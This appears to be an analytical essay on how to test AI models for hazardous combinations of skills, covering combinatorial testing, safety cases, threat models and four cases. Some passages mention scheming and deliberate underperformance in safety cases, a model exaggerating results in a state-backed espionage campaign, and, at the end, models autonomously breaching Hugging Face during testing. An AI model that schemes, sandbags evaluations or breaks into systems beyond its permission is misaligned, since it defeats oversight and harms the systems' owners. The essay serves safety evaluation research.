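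If complicated failures tended to escape testing, products already in use should have failed in more complicated ways than systems still in development. Kuhn and colleagues expected this, but their data suggested the opposite. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* also cites studies in which covering all four-way to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found. These studies largely answer the objection for programs small enough to test exhaustively. For larger programs, the rule remains an extrapolation, and NIST warns that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

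Testing every pair of inputs can still miss many bugs. In tests of an expert system that planned the activities of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, this method found over 80% of two kinds of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface.

More recent evidence on ordinary software favours coverage. Qin and colleagues built 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects, including Linux and Drupal, and compared each set's coverage with the number of faults it detected. They conclude that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well it finds faults.

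Kuhn and colleagues limit their claim to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Each input must also have a small number of discrete values, or values that the tester can sort into classes that behave alike. The tester also needs to know how many conditions a failure can require. Nobody can know this in advance, so Kuhn and colleagues suggest studying the history of similar systems. If no failure of a certain kind of software has ever needed more than four conditions, the tester might cover all five-way combinations.

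### Whether the rule carries over to skills

Nobody seems to have compiled such a history for the hazardous capabilities of AI models, and the software record may not be a good substitute. Kacker and Kuhn explain the rule with a model based on branch conditions, the checks that determine what a program does next. Most of these checks involve few variables, so most failures do too. But a neural network's skills come from training, and no programmer wrote an "if" statement for each combination. Small combinations may still account for most of what an AI model can do, but that would need its own evidence.

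If the rule did carry over, with the same maximum of six, covering every six-way combination of 1,000 skills would take at least 35 billion tasks of 20 skills each and cost more than $10 trillion.

Another difficulty is that the rule concerns failures, whereas a hazardous capability is something at which a model succeeds. When ordinary software passes a test with 20 settings, the tester can clear every combination of those settings, because any combination that causes a failure would have caused one in the test. A tester looking for hazardous capabilities hopes to see the model fail, but a model may fail a 20-skill task because it lacks one skill, even if the other 19 work together perfectly. The failure is therefore almost no evidence about any particular pair. The lower bounds in the first table apply to the testing needed to show that combinations work, whereas a developer who wants to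 rule out a hazard needs to show that they don't.

Grading each step separately recovers some of the lost information, but a grader can mark only the steps that the model reaches. If the model fails at the sixth step and cannot continue, it has shown that five skills work together, which covers only ten of the 190 pairs. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the model will finish the task in 12% of attempts and demonstrate about 49 pairs per attempt on average. At 70%, it will finish about once in 1,250 attempts and demonstrate about five pairs on average. A tester who planned 2,629 tasks, assuming that each would cover 190 pairs, would therefore leave most pairs untested.

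One remedy is to give the model the correct result whenever it fails a step, so that it can attempt the next one. Handing back an intermediate result made a large difference in the digit experiments of *When Skills Fail to Compose*. A test with this help no longer measures what the model can do alone, but it may fairly represent what the model can do with a user who has enough expertise to correct its mistakes.

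Testing skills in every order requires more tasks. A task that uses its 20 skills in a fixed order contains each pair in only one direction, so covering both directions doubles the minimum for pairs to 5,258 tasks. The minimum rises to about 875,000 for triples, which have six possible orders, and to about 64 billion for fives. Pairs require even more tasks if one skill has to directly follow the other, because a task with 20 steps has only 19 such transitions. Covering all 999,000 ordered pairs would then take at least 52,579 tasks.

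Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. They give the example of the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events left critical processes waiting for one another. The behaviour of an AI agent that browses, writes code and reacts to the results routinely depends on such sequences.

The requirement for a few discrete values is also harder to meet for a skill than for a switch, which is either on or off. A model may read a simple street map well and a geological survey badly. A tester who marks map reading as covered after testing only one of these runs the same risk as one who merges skills into groups.

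### Finding the combination responsible

Even a clear result from a long task may be hard to interpret. If a model completes a harmful task with 20 skills, the tester knows that the full set is enough, but perhaps only three of them were needed. If the model fails, the cause could be any of the 20 single skills, any of the 190 pairs, or a larger combination. Serra and colleagues note that testers can run additional tests to isolate the combination responsible for a fault. These tests are not part of the array, so the lower bounds do not include them.

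Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, show what this takes with only two changes. They tested models that answer questions about images, altering both the image and the wording of the question. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained the kind of errors that text-scanning software makes. When both changes occurred together, it answered "Brown". To know that the combination caused the error, Wan and Wang needed the model's answers to the original question and to each change alone, with exactly the same blurred image and misspelt words. Without those answers, they could not have ruled out that the blur alone caused the error.

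With two changes, that means three extra tests. With 20 skills there are over a million subsets, so nobody could run all the matched tests. A tester could instead supply the result of one step at a time, so that the model doesn't need the skill that step requires, and see whether it still completes the task. This takes only 20 further tests if the outcome never varies by chance, but it can mislead if two skills can substitute for each other.

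### Coverage in neural networks

Researchers have applied coverage to neural networks in two ways. Some measure how much of a network's internal activity a set of tests triggers. Others cover combinations of input features, as testers do with ordinary software.

The internal measures have a poor record. The best known is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such methods. In one early experiment it describes, neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the error rate on natural inputs. Tests with high coverage had seemed effective largely because researchers had built them from inputs designed to fool the network. Other experiments found only weak links between coverage and a model's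 robustness or fairness.

One measure, surprise coverage, compares the network's activity on test inputs with its activity on training data, and it did correlate with error detection. But Guo and colleagues conclude that tests with greater internal coverage do not necessarily find more errors. They also describe coverage testing of language models such as the GPT series as largely unexplored.

A more basic problem is that a coverage measure can fall when tests are added. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined Neural Coverage, a leading measure that tracks how widely the outputs of neurons vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. If the tester keeps those tests and adds two more, with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, and coverage falls with it.

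The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that reordering the same tests could reduce the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop. Covering arrays avoid both problems, because a new test never removes a combination from the covered set, and the tester is finished once that set contains every combination.

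Covering combinations of input features has worked better. Kim and colleagues mention a method that uses a second network to reduce images to a small number of underlying features and then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. This coverage correlated strongly with the number of faults detected.

*TestifAI* uses results from small combinations to predict results for larger ones. It tests four image models and one language model on inputs disturbed in several ways, such as changing the brightness of a picture or adding typing errors to a sentence. Three disturbances with six levels each, including "none", make 216 settings. The researchers ran the 91 settings with at most two disturbances active, trained a statistical model on the results, and used it to predict the tested model's accuracy on the other 125. Over 90% of the prediction errors across all 216 settings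 were within ten percentage points. In the hardest region, where all three disturbances were fairly strong, the predicted average accuracy was off by at most 10.9 points.

These results suggest that much of the effect of larger combinations can be predicted from pairs, as one would expect if something like the interaction rule held. But *TestifAI* predicts only average accuracy over a whole set of inputs, and it warns that its predictions may be wrong when three or more disturbances together have an effect that no pair reveals.

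A low average failure rate can also hide how many questions fail under at least one combination of changes. Wan and Wang applied five kinds of image disturbance and five kinds of text disturbance, each at four strengths, to 1,500 questions. This gave 40 single changes and 400 joint changes per question, which they tested on four open models, collecting 2.6 million responses. For two versions of the Qwen model, among questions that had passed every single-change test, fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed, but between 26% and 29% of the questions failed at least one joint test.

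Because Wan and Wang had run every joint test, they could check how many of the vulnerable questions a smaller set of tests would have found. The table gives the results for 25 joint tests per question.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65% | 68% |
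| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 found fewer vulnerable questions than starting with the strongest disturbances. The arrays covered every pair of values among four factors, the kind and strength of each disturbance, but many failures depended on a particular combination of all four. An array covering every four-way combination would have found them, but it would have required all 400 tests.

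The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and an image disturbance is not a skill. Still, the comparison is unusually direct because the researchers knew the complete set of failures in advance. Knowing where earlier models had failed was more useful than covering the pairs evenly. But Wan and Wang estimate that learning the order from other models took between 327,000 and 420,000 queries, while applying it to 300 questions on a new model took about 10,000 to 13,000.

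## Testing only the combinations that could cause serious harm

In the experiments with disturbed images, the best search began where other models had already failed. Testers of hazardous capabilities can similarly start from the ways people cause serious harm. Most combinations of skills are irrelevant to these. For example, combining map reading with metaphor and chess endangers no one, so testers can safely skip it.

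This reply rejects the sixth premise of the combinatorial argument, that assurance requires checking every combination. It also depends on the claim that the dangerous combinations cluster along a few routes to harm that experts can describe in advance. If they were scattered at random among the 8.25 trillion sets of five skills, knowing that they were rare would not help anyone find them.

### From a harm to a list of tests

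Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show the method for cyberattacks. It runs backwards from the harm to the tests:

1. Name the harm, such as serious damage from a cyberattack.
2. List the routes to it. Each route has an attacker, a method and a target. In one of their examples, a person without technical training uses a model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
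3. Work out which skills the route requires. Here the attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it.
4. Choose safe tasks that stand in for those skills. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.
5. Set a threshold for each task and compare the model's results with it.

The number of tests now depends on the number of routes rather than the number of possible combinations. Twenty routes with ten necessary skills each would require 200 skill tests, plus 20 tests of complete routes. Running each test 100 times at $300 a run would cost $6.6 million, compared with about $2.5 quadrillion for testing every set of five skills once.

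Choosing which combinations to test requires knowing a great deal about how people cause harm. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on earlier research and expert advice, and note that governments keep some methods of attack secret. They recommend testing at least the easiest routes, meaning those that demand the least sophisticated capabilities. They argue that a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models. A model that fails at something a beginner finds easy might still manage something experts find difficult, in which case its failure on the easy route would be weak evidence about the others.

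### What one missing skill rules out

Suppose a model reliably lacks one of the 1,000 skills on a tester's list. Every combination that contains the skill drops out. A set of five that includes it has four other members, chosen from the remaining 999 skills, so the number of such sets is

999! / (4! × 995!) = 41,251,456,251.

Finding that the model lacks one skill removes about 41 billion combinations, but that is only 0.5% of all the sets of five. A tester would have to find about 130 missing skills to remove half of them. The finding is much more useful if the missing skill is necessary for a particular harm, because the other 99.5% of combinations cannot cause that harm either, and the tester can ignore them when testing for it.

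*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. A direct inability argument relies on tests of the dangerous action itself, while an indirect one relies on showing that the model lacks a skill the action requires. Indirect arguments are attractive for assessing manipulation because realistic direct tests need human participants. Testers can instead examine whether a model understands its own situation, plans strategically and works out what other people think.

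A skill can be necessary for one route to a harm without being necessary for the harm itself. A burglar who cannot pick locks, for example, may climb through a window. To rule out a harm, a tester therefore has to find a missing skill on every route to it. Suppose there are three routes, which require skills A and B, A and C, and B and C. A model that lacks only A can still take the route that uses B and C, so it has to lack two of the three skills before all the routes are closed. If there is a fourth route that nobody has thought of, even lacking all three may not be enough.

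Calling a skill necessary therefore means claiming that every route to the harm requires it, including unknown routes. The nature of the harm sometimes supports that claim. For example, a plan that depends on a physical object has to include a way of getting it. It is much harder to name a skill that every possible act of fraud or persuasion requires.

The tester must also be right that the skill is missing. If a test has a 5% chance of overlooking a skill that the model has, an argument that rests on one missing skill has the same 5% chance of being wrong. If the route requires two skills and the tests find both missing, the chance that both findings are wrong falls to 0.25%, provided the errors are independent. If a shared flaw makes both tests fail together, the chance stays at 5%.

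Reviewers raised this problem in response to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of its own, partly because it lacked stealth and an understanding of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes three "counter-cases" written to argue the other side. In one, the reviewers object that the tests of situational awareness were narrow and that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. They also argue that tests of a black-box model's behaviour cannot alone justify a decision with very high stakes. The company also had no proof that the model was not underperforming on purpose.

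### How safety cases set out the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a current AI model. The sketch breaks the claim that the model cannot cause serious harm into a series of capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model has crossed none of them.

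Goemans and colleagues work out the cyber version in much more detail. They break each claim into narrower supporting claims until these are specific enough to test. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons a step might fail even if the evidence is sound. The table summarises the main steps.

| Step | What has to be true | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| From the harm to the routes | The list includes every route that matters | Secret or entirely new methods of attack |
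| From the routes to the tasks | A model that fails the tasks would also fail in reality | Evaluators choose tasks the model does badly; skills interact |
| From the tasks to the results | The test brought out the model's best performance | Weak elicitation; deliberate underperformance |

Because skills can interact, the combinatorial problem recurs on a smaller scale. Separate scores for finding flaws and exploiting them may not show what a model can do when it uses both skills. For a single route, it is practical to test the whole route from beginning to end as well as its parts.

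Novel attacks are much harder to deal with. The template divides all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every possibility by definition, but its tests apply only to the conventional ones. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues require the developer to monitor for them after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and be able to withdraw the model quickly. They acknowledge that harm might spread faster than the developer could respond, that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product, and that nobody can recall a model once its files are public. The untested combinations that worry a proponent of the combinatorial argument all fall into this part of the case, which has no pre-release tests.

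Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this part of the template from the standpoint of safety engineering. They object that the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks rests on evidence with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. They also object to treating safety as something to establish at the time of release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and pre-release tests, such as firing birds at the blades, are only one part of the argument for their safety. An AI developer who relies mainly on a lack of bad test results has a much weaker argument.

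Doubt also grows with the number of claims an argument depends on. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If a case needed six independent claims and a developer was 90% sure of each, the probability that all six were true would be about 53%.

### Who else can supply the skill

An inability argument fails if the model has the skill after all. The simplest way for testers to miss a skill is weak elicitation. For example, a tester who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness might have listed the underlying skill as missing. Goemans and colleagues say that, for the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no known method would predictably produce a large gain. Even this may not be enough, because a government could have secret training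 material better than the tester's. A lower threshold for action leaves some margin for such cases.

Even if the model does lack the skill, something else may supply it. Suppose a route needs four skills. The model has two, the attacker has one, and ordinary software provides the last. The model cannot complete the route alone, but the attacker can with the model's help. A tool that supplies the one missing skill restores all 41 billion combinations that were removed because the model lacked it.

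Which missing skills are reassuring therefore depends on the attacker being considered. If a model cannot write a program, that protects against a person who cannot write one either, but hardly against a professional programmer. The tester has to look for a skill that the route requires and the attacker cannot get elsewhere. Goemans and colleagues build this into their thresholds by asking whether a technical non-expert who uses the model performs as well as someone at the next level up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". They also want separate tests of the model as an agent, because an attacker with technical skills could build software around it that achieves more than the attacker could through a chat window.

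*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the same weakness among the defeaters of a later safety case that inherited parts of Google DeepMind's. Tools, scaffolding, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed system a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked. The paper describes many of the defeaters as fatal to an argument from inability alone. They weaken the whole safety case less because it also relies on controls, which are safeguards meant to work even if the model is capable of harm. The paper also finds strong reasons to remove the inability argument altogether.

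### Which harms developers choose

A developer has to choose which harms to test for before anyone can list the routes to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a capability has to meet five criteria before OpenAI treats it as relevant. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists them: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse.

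Measurability is the only one of these five criteria that describes the state of testing rather than the danger, so OpenAI can leave a serious danger off the main list because nobody yet knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts such cases in a second group, the "Research Categories", which include autonomous replication and the ability to bypass safety mechanisms. The Decoder reports that the company was still developing threat models and tests for them.

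The European Union's Code of Practice specifies four risks for developers to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI describes as a response to "specific regulatory obligations", has the same four. These overlap with the three Tracked Categories, which include AI self-improvement but not harmful manipulation. Each list reflects a judgment about which dangers deserve a full set of tests, so a combination that is dangerous in some other way gets less attention. The Code's four categories are a minimum, since it also calls for developers to look for further risks themselves.

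OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, within each of its Tracked Categories. Thresholds like these let a developer state precisely what it is testing for, which it could not do when the goal was to show that no combination is hazardous. The developer may still be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### When the tests cannot settle the question

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a simple mathematical account of why this happens. They place danger on a single scale and assume that a test can reveal a level of danger only if the model has reached it. The highest level that any test reveals is then a lower bound on how dangerous the model is. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity *r*, and the model is a distance *d* beyond a threshold, the probability that they reveal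 the crossing is

1 − e^(−*rd*).

At the threshold, *d* is zero and so is the probability of detection. If *r* is 1, the probability is 63% when the model is one unit past the threshold and 86% at two units. A developer who waits for a positive result will therefore tend to act late. More sensitive tests shorten the delay. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Their single scale is a considerable simplification, since a model may be well past the threshold on one route to harm and far short of it on another.

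Developers can also act before the evidence is conclusive instead of waiting for a positive result. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, which it had not yet released. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction.

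The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release. It had taken a similar approach to biology in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold.

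On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary. By then OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion before tightening its controls, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

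One case cannot show how often such caution is justified. A developer that treats every uncertain result as positive will sometimes restrict a model that was never dangerous, and even warranted restrictions have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security flaws.

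Precaution also requires rules about what to do next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, the company was preparing another version of the framework while it already had a possibly Critical model in its laboratory. A developer can also say that it cannot rule out a capability only after somebody has defined it and begun to test for it.

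### Computing what a set of capabilities can reach

So far, the list of routes has come from experts. If testers knew all the rules for how capabilities combine, a computer could work out the routes.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents each rule as a set of conditions and a set of results that the system gains when all the conditions are present. One example is software that books trips. Given a customer's request, it can search for flights, search for hotels and check visa requirements. It needs both searches and the customer's profile to find the best price. It needs the best price and the visa check to book a flight.

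Suppose the owner forbids the software to book flights. A program that can only interpret requests stops after the searches and the visa check. A program that has only the customer's profile can't act on it. Both are safe by the owner's standard. Together they can find the best price and use it, along with the visa check, to book the flight.

Spera's central theorem is that two sets of capabilities may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule, under which *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce the forbidden capability *f*. A system with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ cannot reach *f*, but a system with both can. The result depends on the rule requiring both capabilities. If every rule had a single condition, one of the parts could already reach anything the joint system could, so checking the parts separately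 would be enough.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The theorem is useful because it shows that checking components separately, however carefully, cannot guarantee that the whole is safe unless the tester also knows that no rule joins them. Rules with several conditions seem to be common in practice. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 published examples of tasks that use several software tools. An automatic procedure identified the rules in part of the sample, and checks on two further collections were still pending.

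Once the rules are known, it is easy to compute every capability a system can reach. The computer starts with the capabilities the system already has and keeps a count, for each rule, of the conditions still missing. Whenever the system gains a capability, the computer subtracts one from the count of each rule that requires it. When a count reaches zero, the computer adds that rule's results to the system's capabilities. It stops when there is nothing left to add. In the travel example, two initial capabilities grow to twelve in five rounds.

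With *n* capabilities and *m* rules of at most *k* conditions each, the time required grows in proportion to

*n* + *mk*.

For 1,000 skills and a million rules with five conditions each, this takes about five million elementary steps. An ordinary computer can finish them almost at once, because it doesn't have to go through the 8.25 trillion combinations.

A complete list of the minimal dangerous combinations can be much longer than the list of rules. If a harmful task has ten steps and either of two skills will do for each, 20 skills produce 1,024 different minimal combinations. Spera also claims that even checking whether one given combination is minimal belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution. This appears to be a mistake, because a tester can compute what the combination reaches, then remove each skill in turn and recompute. For a set of five skills, that takes only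 six quick computations.

The main difficulty is finding the rules. A developer can often read the rules for installed tools in the documentation. For a model's learned skills, however, the tester is trying to discover which sets of five skills produce a hazardous capability, and there are 8.25 trillion candidate sets, the same number as in the original count. Spera mentions in the abstract that a computer could learn the rules from records of past behaviour, but the number of records grows as *n*^(2*k*), which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 skills and five conditions. Spera treats the problem as open in the paper's closing section.

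Spera also assumes that a rule always works when its conditions are met, but models are less dependable. In the experiments with strings of digits, models that could perform two operations separately usually failed to perform both in one prompt. The theory does not yet cover rules that succeed only some of the time.

### Checking installable skills against ten patterns

Researchers have tried the whole method on installable skills, from listing dangerous patterns to checking every pair. *When Safe Skills Collide* presents SkillReact, a system that scans the instructions and code of packages for eight abilities, such as reading files, using login credentials, starting other programs and sending data over a network. Its ten forbidden patterns are sets of two or three abilities that together could allow a known kind of attack. The researchers drew the patterns from earlier security studies and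 guides.

Of the 1,520 packages, 869 matched a forbidden pattern on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because the two packages together had all the abilities in at least one pattern.

A flag means only that the ingredients seem to be present. The scanner reacts to words as well as code, so a sentence telling users they need no access keys can make a package appear to handle credentials. To estimate how many flags were real risks, the researchers drew 20 matches for each pattern. Two language models assessed each match, and then a person reviewed it. After weighting the patterns by frequency, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

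A pair can match several patterns, so the 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 matches. The last column of the table shows each pattern's number of matches multiplied by its share of real risks in the audit.

| Abilities in the pattern | Matches | Real risks in the audit | Estimated real risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files, send data out | 33,708 | 2 of 20 | 3,400 |
| Read system settings, send data out | 17,808 | 5 of 20 | 4,500 |
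| Use credentials, send data out | 13,568 | 5 of 20 | 3,400 |
| Read files, use credentials, send data out | 6,996 | 5 of 20 | 1,700 |
| The six other patterns | 6,798 | 22 of 120 | 1,400 |

These results support the claim that dangerous combinations cluster. About 90% of the estimated real risks fall under four patterns, all of which involve sending data out over a network. A registry that restricted this ability could address most of those risks without examining pairs. The figures also support the weaker claim that most combinations are harmless. If a pair's matches tend to be all real or all false, about 4% of all pairs carry a real risk of a known kind.

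Some of the clustering comes from the catalogue itself, because seven of the ten patterns include sending data out. The samples are also small. If the reviewer had accepted four of the 20 file-reading matches instead of two, the estimate for that pattern would have doubled. The study had only one reviewer, who saw the language models' verdicts before deciding.

Even when a combination poses a real risk on paper, a model may not act on it. The researchers asked six models to download and run a file, and varied the installed packages. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no packages installed, and in 11 of 18 with a pair that matched the relevant pattern. The request and the model's willingness to comply mattered more than the combination.

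The catalogue also determines how large a dangerous combination can be. Each of the three patterns with three abilities contains a shorter pattern with two, so any collection of packages that SkillReact would flag already includes a flagged pair or a single flagged package. Checking larger groups would therefore never reveal a danger if checking pairs had found none. This follows from how the researchers wrote the patterns and is not evidence that real hazards never require three packages.

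This kind of scanner cannot find a danger that its patterns leave out. The researchers claim completeness only within their ten patterns, and only if the scanner has identified the abilities correctly. All 200 matches in the audit came from flagged pairs. Nobody reviewed the 164,500 pairs that the scanner passed, so the study provides no estimate of how many risks the scanner missed.

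## What discovered hazards show about where to look

SkillReact could find only the dangers in its ten patterns, and a developer who tests only the routes to harm on a list has the same limitation. Developers can judge such a list by comparing it with hazards discovered later. If these mostly fall into categories that developers had already named, testers who use threat models are looking in roughly the right places, but if many fall elsewhere, they are looking in the wrong places, however many tests they run.

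Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough of a public record for this comparison.

### Locating photographs with o3

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. Both could search the web, and could crop, rotate and enlarge a picture while reasoning about it. According to TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025), users quickly discovered that o3 was good at working out the city, and even the restaurant or bar, where someone had taken a photograph. This took little effort. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, recommends giving the model a photo with no obvious landmarks and asking it to guess where it was taken. He first had to turn off ChatGPT's memory features, because the model would otherwise use clues from his earlier conversations.

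A stalker could use this ability to find someone from a holiday picture, but it did not fall under any of the three Tracked Categories in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had updated the same week. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Finding one person can be serious for that person, but it is far below this threshold. OpenAI leaves lesser harms to its other safety work.

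The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report published with the models, describes tests for two related risks: that the models would identify people in photographs, and that they would draw unfounded conclusions about them. o3 passed 95% of the adversarial identification tests. But refusing to name a person gives limited protection if the model will still work out where they are, and TechCrunch noted that the report did not address this.

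OpenAI had thought of the hazard before. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) lists location among its privacy tests and warns that it could expose people who do not want to be found. That model could usually identify only the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a precise location "via the model alone". *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024) found existing models very capable at the task and calls the danger "an immediate privacy risk". By 2025 OpenAI's model could also enlarge a shop sign and look it up.

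It is uncertain how much the new combination added. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* relays TechCrunch's observation that GPT-4o, an older model that could not reason through images, often gave the same correct answer. So the hazard may have existed for some time before a craze drew attention to it. To measure what the combination added, a tester would have to give the same model the same photographs with each tool switched on and off, much as Wan and Wang did with their blurred images.

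### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its tool for programming with the Claude models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

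The work combined surveying networks, finding and exploiting flaws, using stolen passwords and sorting stolen data by value. Many of these tasks looked legitimate in isolation. Network scanning, for example, is also routine for defenders. The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, and Anthropic describes the attackers' own programming as "integration rather than novel capabilities". This is close to what the combinatorial argument predicts, since the danger came largely from combining existing abilities.

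The campaign also shows how human help changes what a model can do. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. This would be a serious weakness in a model acting alone, but the operators could check its results. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of an operator's time. At that ratio, one person could supervise more than 20 operations at once, if the approvals were spread out. A test of one model against one target would not reveal this.

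Anthropic had already named the general category in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force at the time. The policy set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. It listed cyber operations separately for further investigation because the company did not yet know where to set a threshold. Its examples included "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". The entry refers to destructive attacks, so it is debatable whether it covered the theft of information. The policy also allowed testing before or after release.

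It is harder to establish whether anyone had tested the combination. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), published two months before the detection, describes tests ranging from single capture-the-flag challenges to simulations of complex networks. *From Scripts to Strategy*, by the outside tester Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), reports that Claude Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25. These tests required several skills at once. But Anthropic does not name the model the attackers used, and the published descriptions do not show whether any test resembled a human team directing groups of agents against many organisations.

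When Anthropic announced the case, it wrote that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that it was struck by how quickly those capabilities had developed at scale.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Testers measured the cyber ability of Claude Mythos Preview before any general release. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to trusted people who defend computer systems, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber part of the model's system card. For later models on general release, the company planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk requests that could serve either attack or defence.

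The same summary shows how easily a tester could have missed the advance. Cybench is a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, of which Anthropic used 35. Mythos Preview solved all of them on the first attempt, as did an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The previous year's Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 89%. Once two models have perfect scores, the test cannot show which is more capable or what either could do on a longer, harder task.

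Britain's AI Security Institute used a wider range of tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It had measured cyber ability since 2023, first with questions in a chat window, then with capture-the-flag challenges, and later with simulated multi-step attacks. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. Its testers explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access, so the results measure what the model can do, not how likely it is to attack on its own.

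In this case the threat model worked as intended. Anthropic had named cyber as a field of concern, testers had built tasks that required long combinations of skills, and they found the ability while access was still limited. The results do not show that testers found every hazardous combination, and a single overall judgment of cyber ability does not identify which skills created the hazard.

### A breach during testing

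The fourth hazard caused harm during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reports that the models acted autonomously during safety testing, and treats the breach as evidence that some of the most dangerous behaviour can emerge before a model's release.

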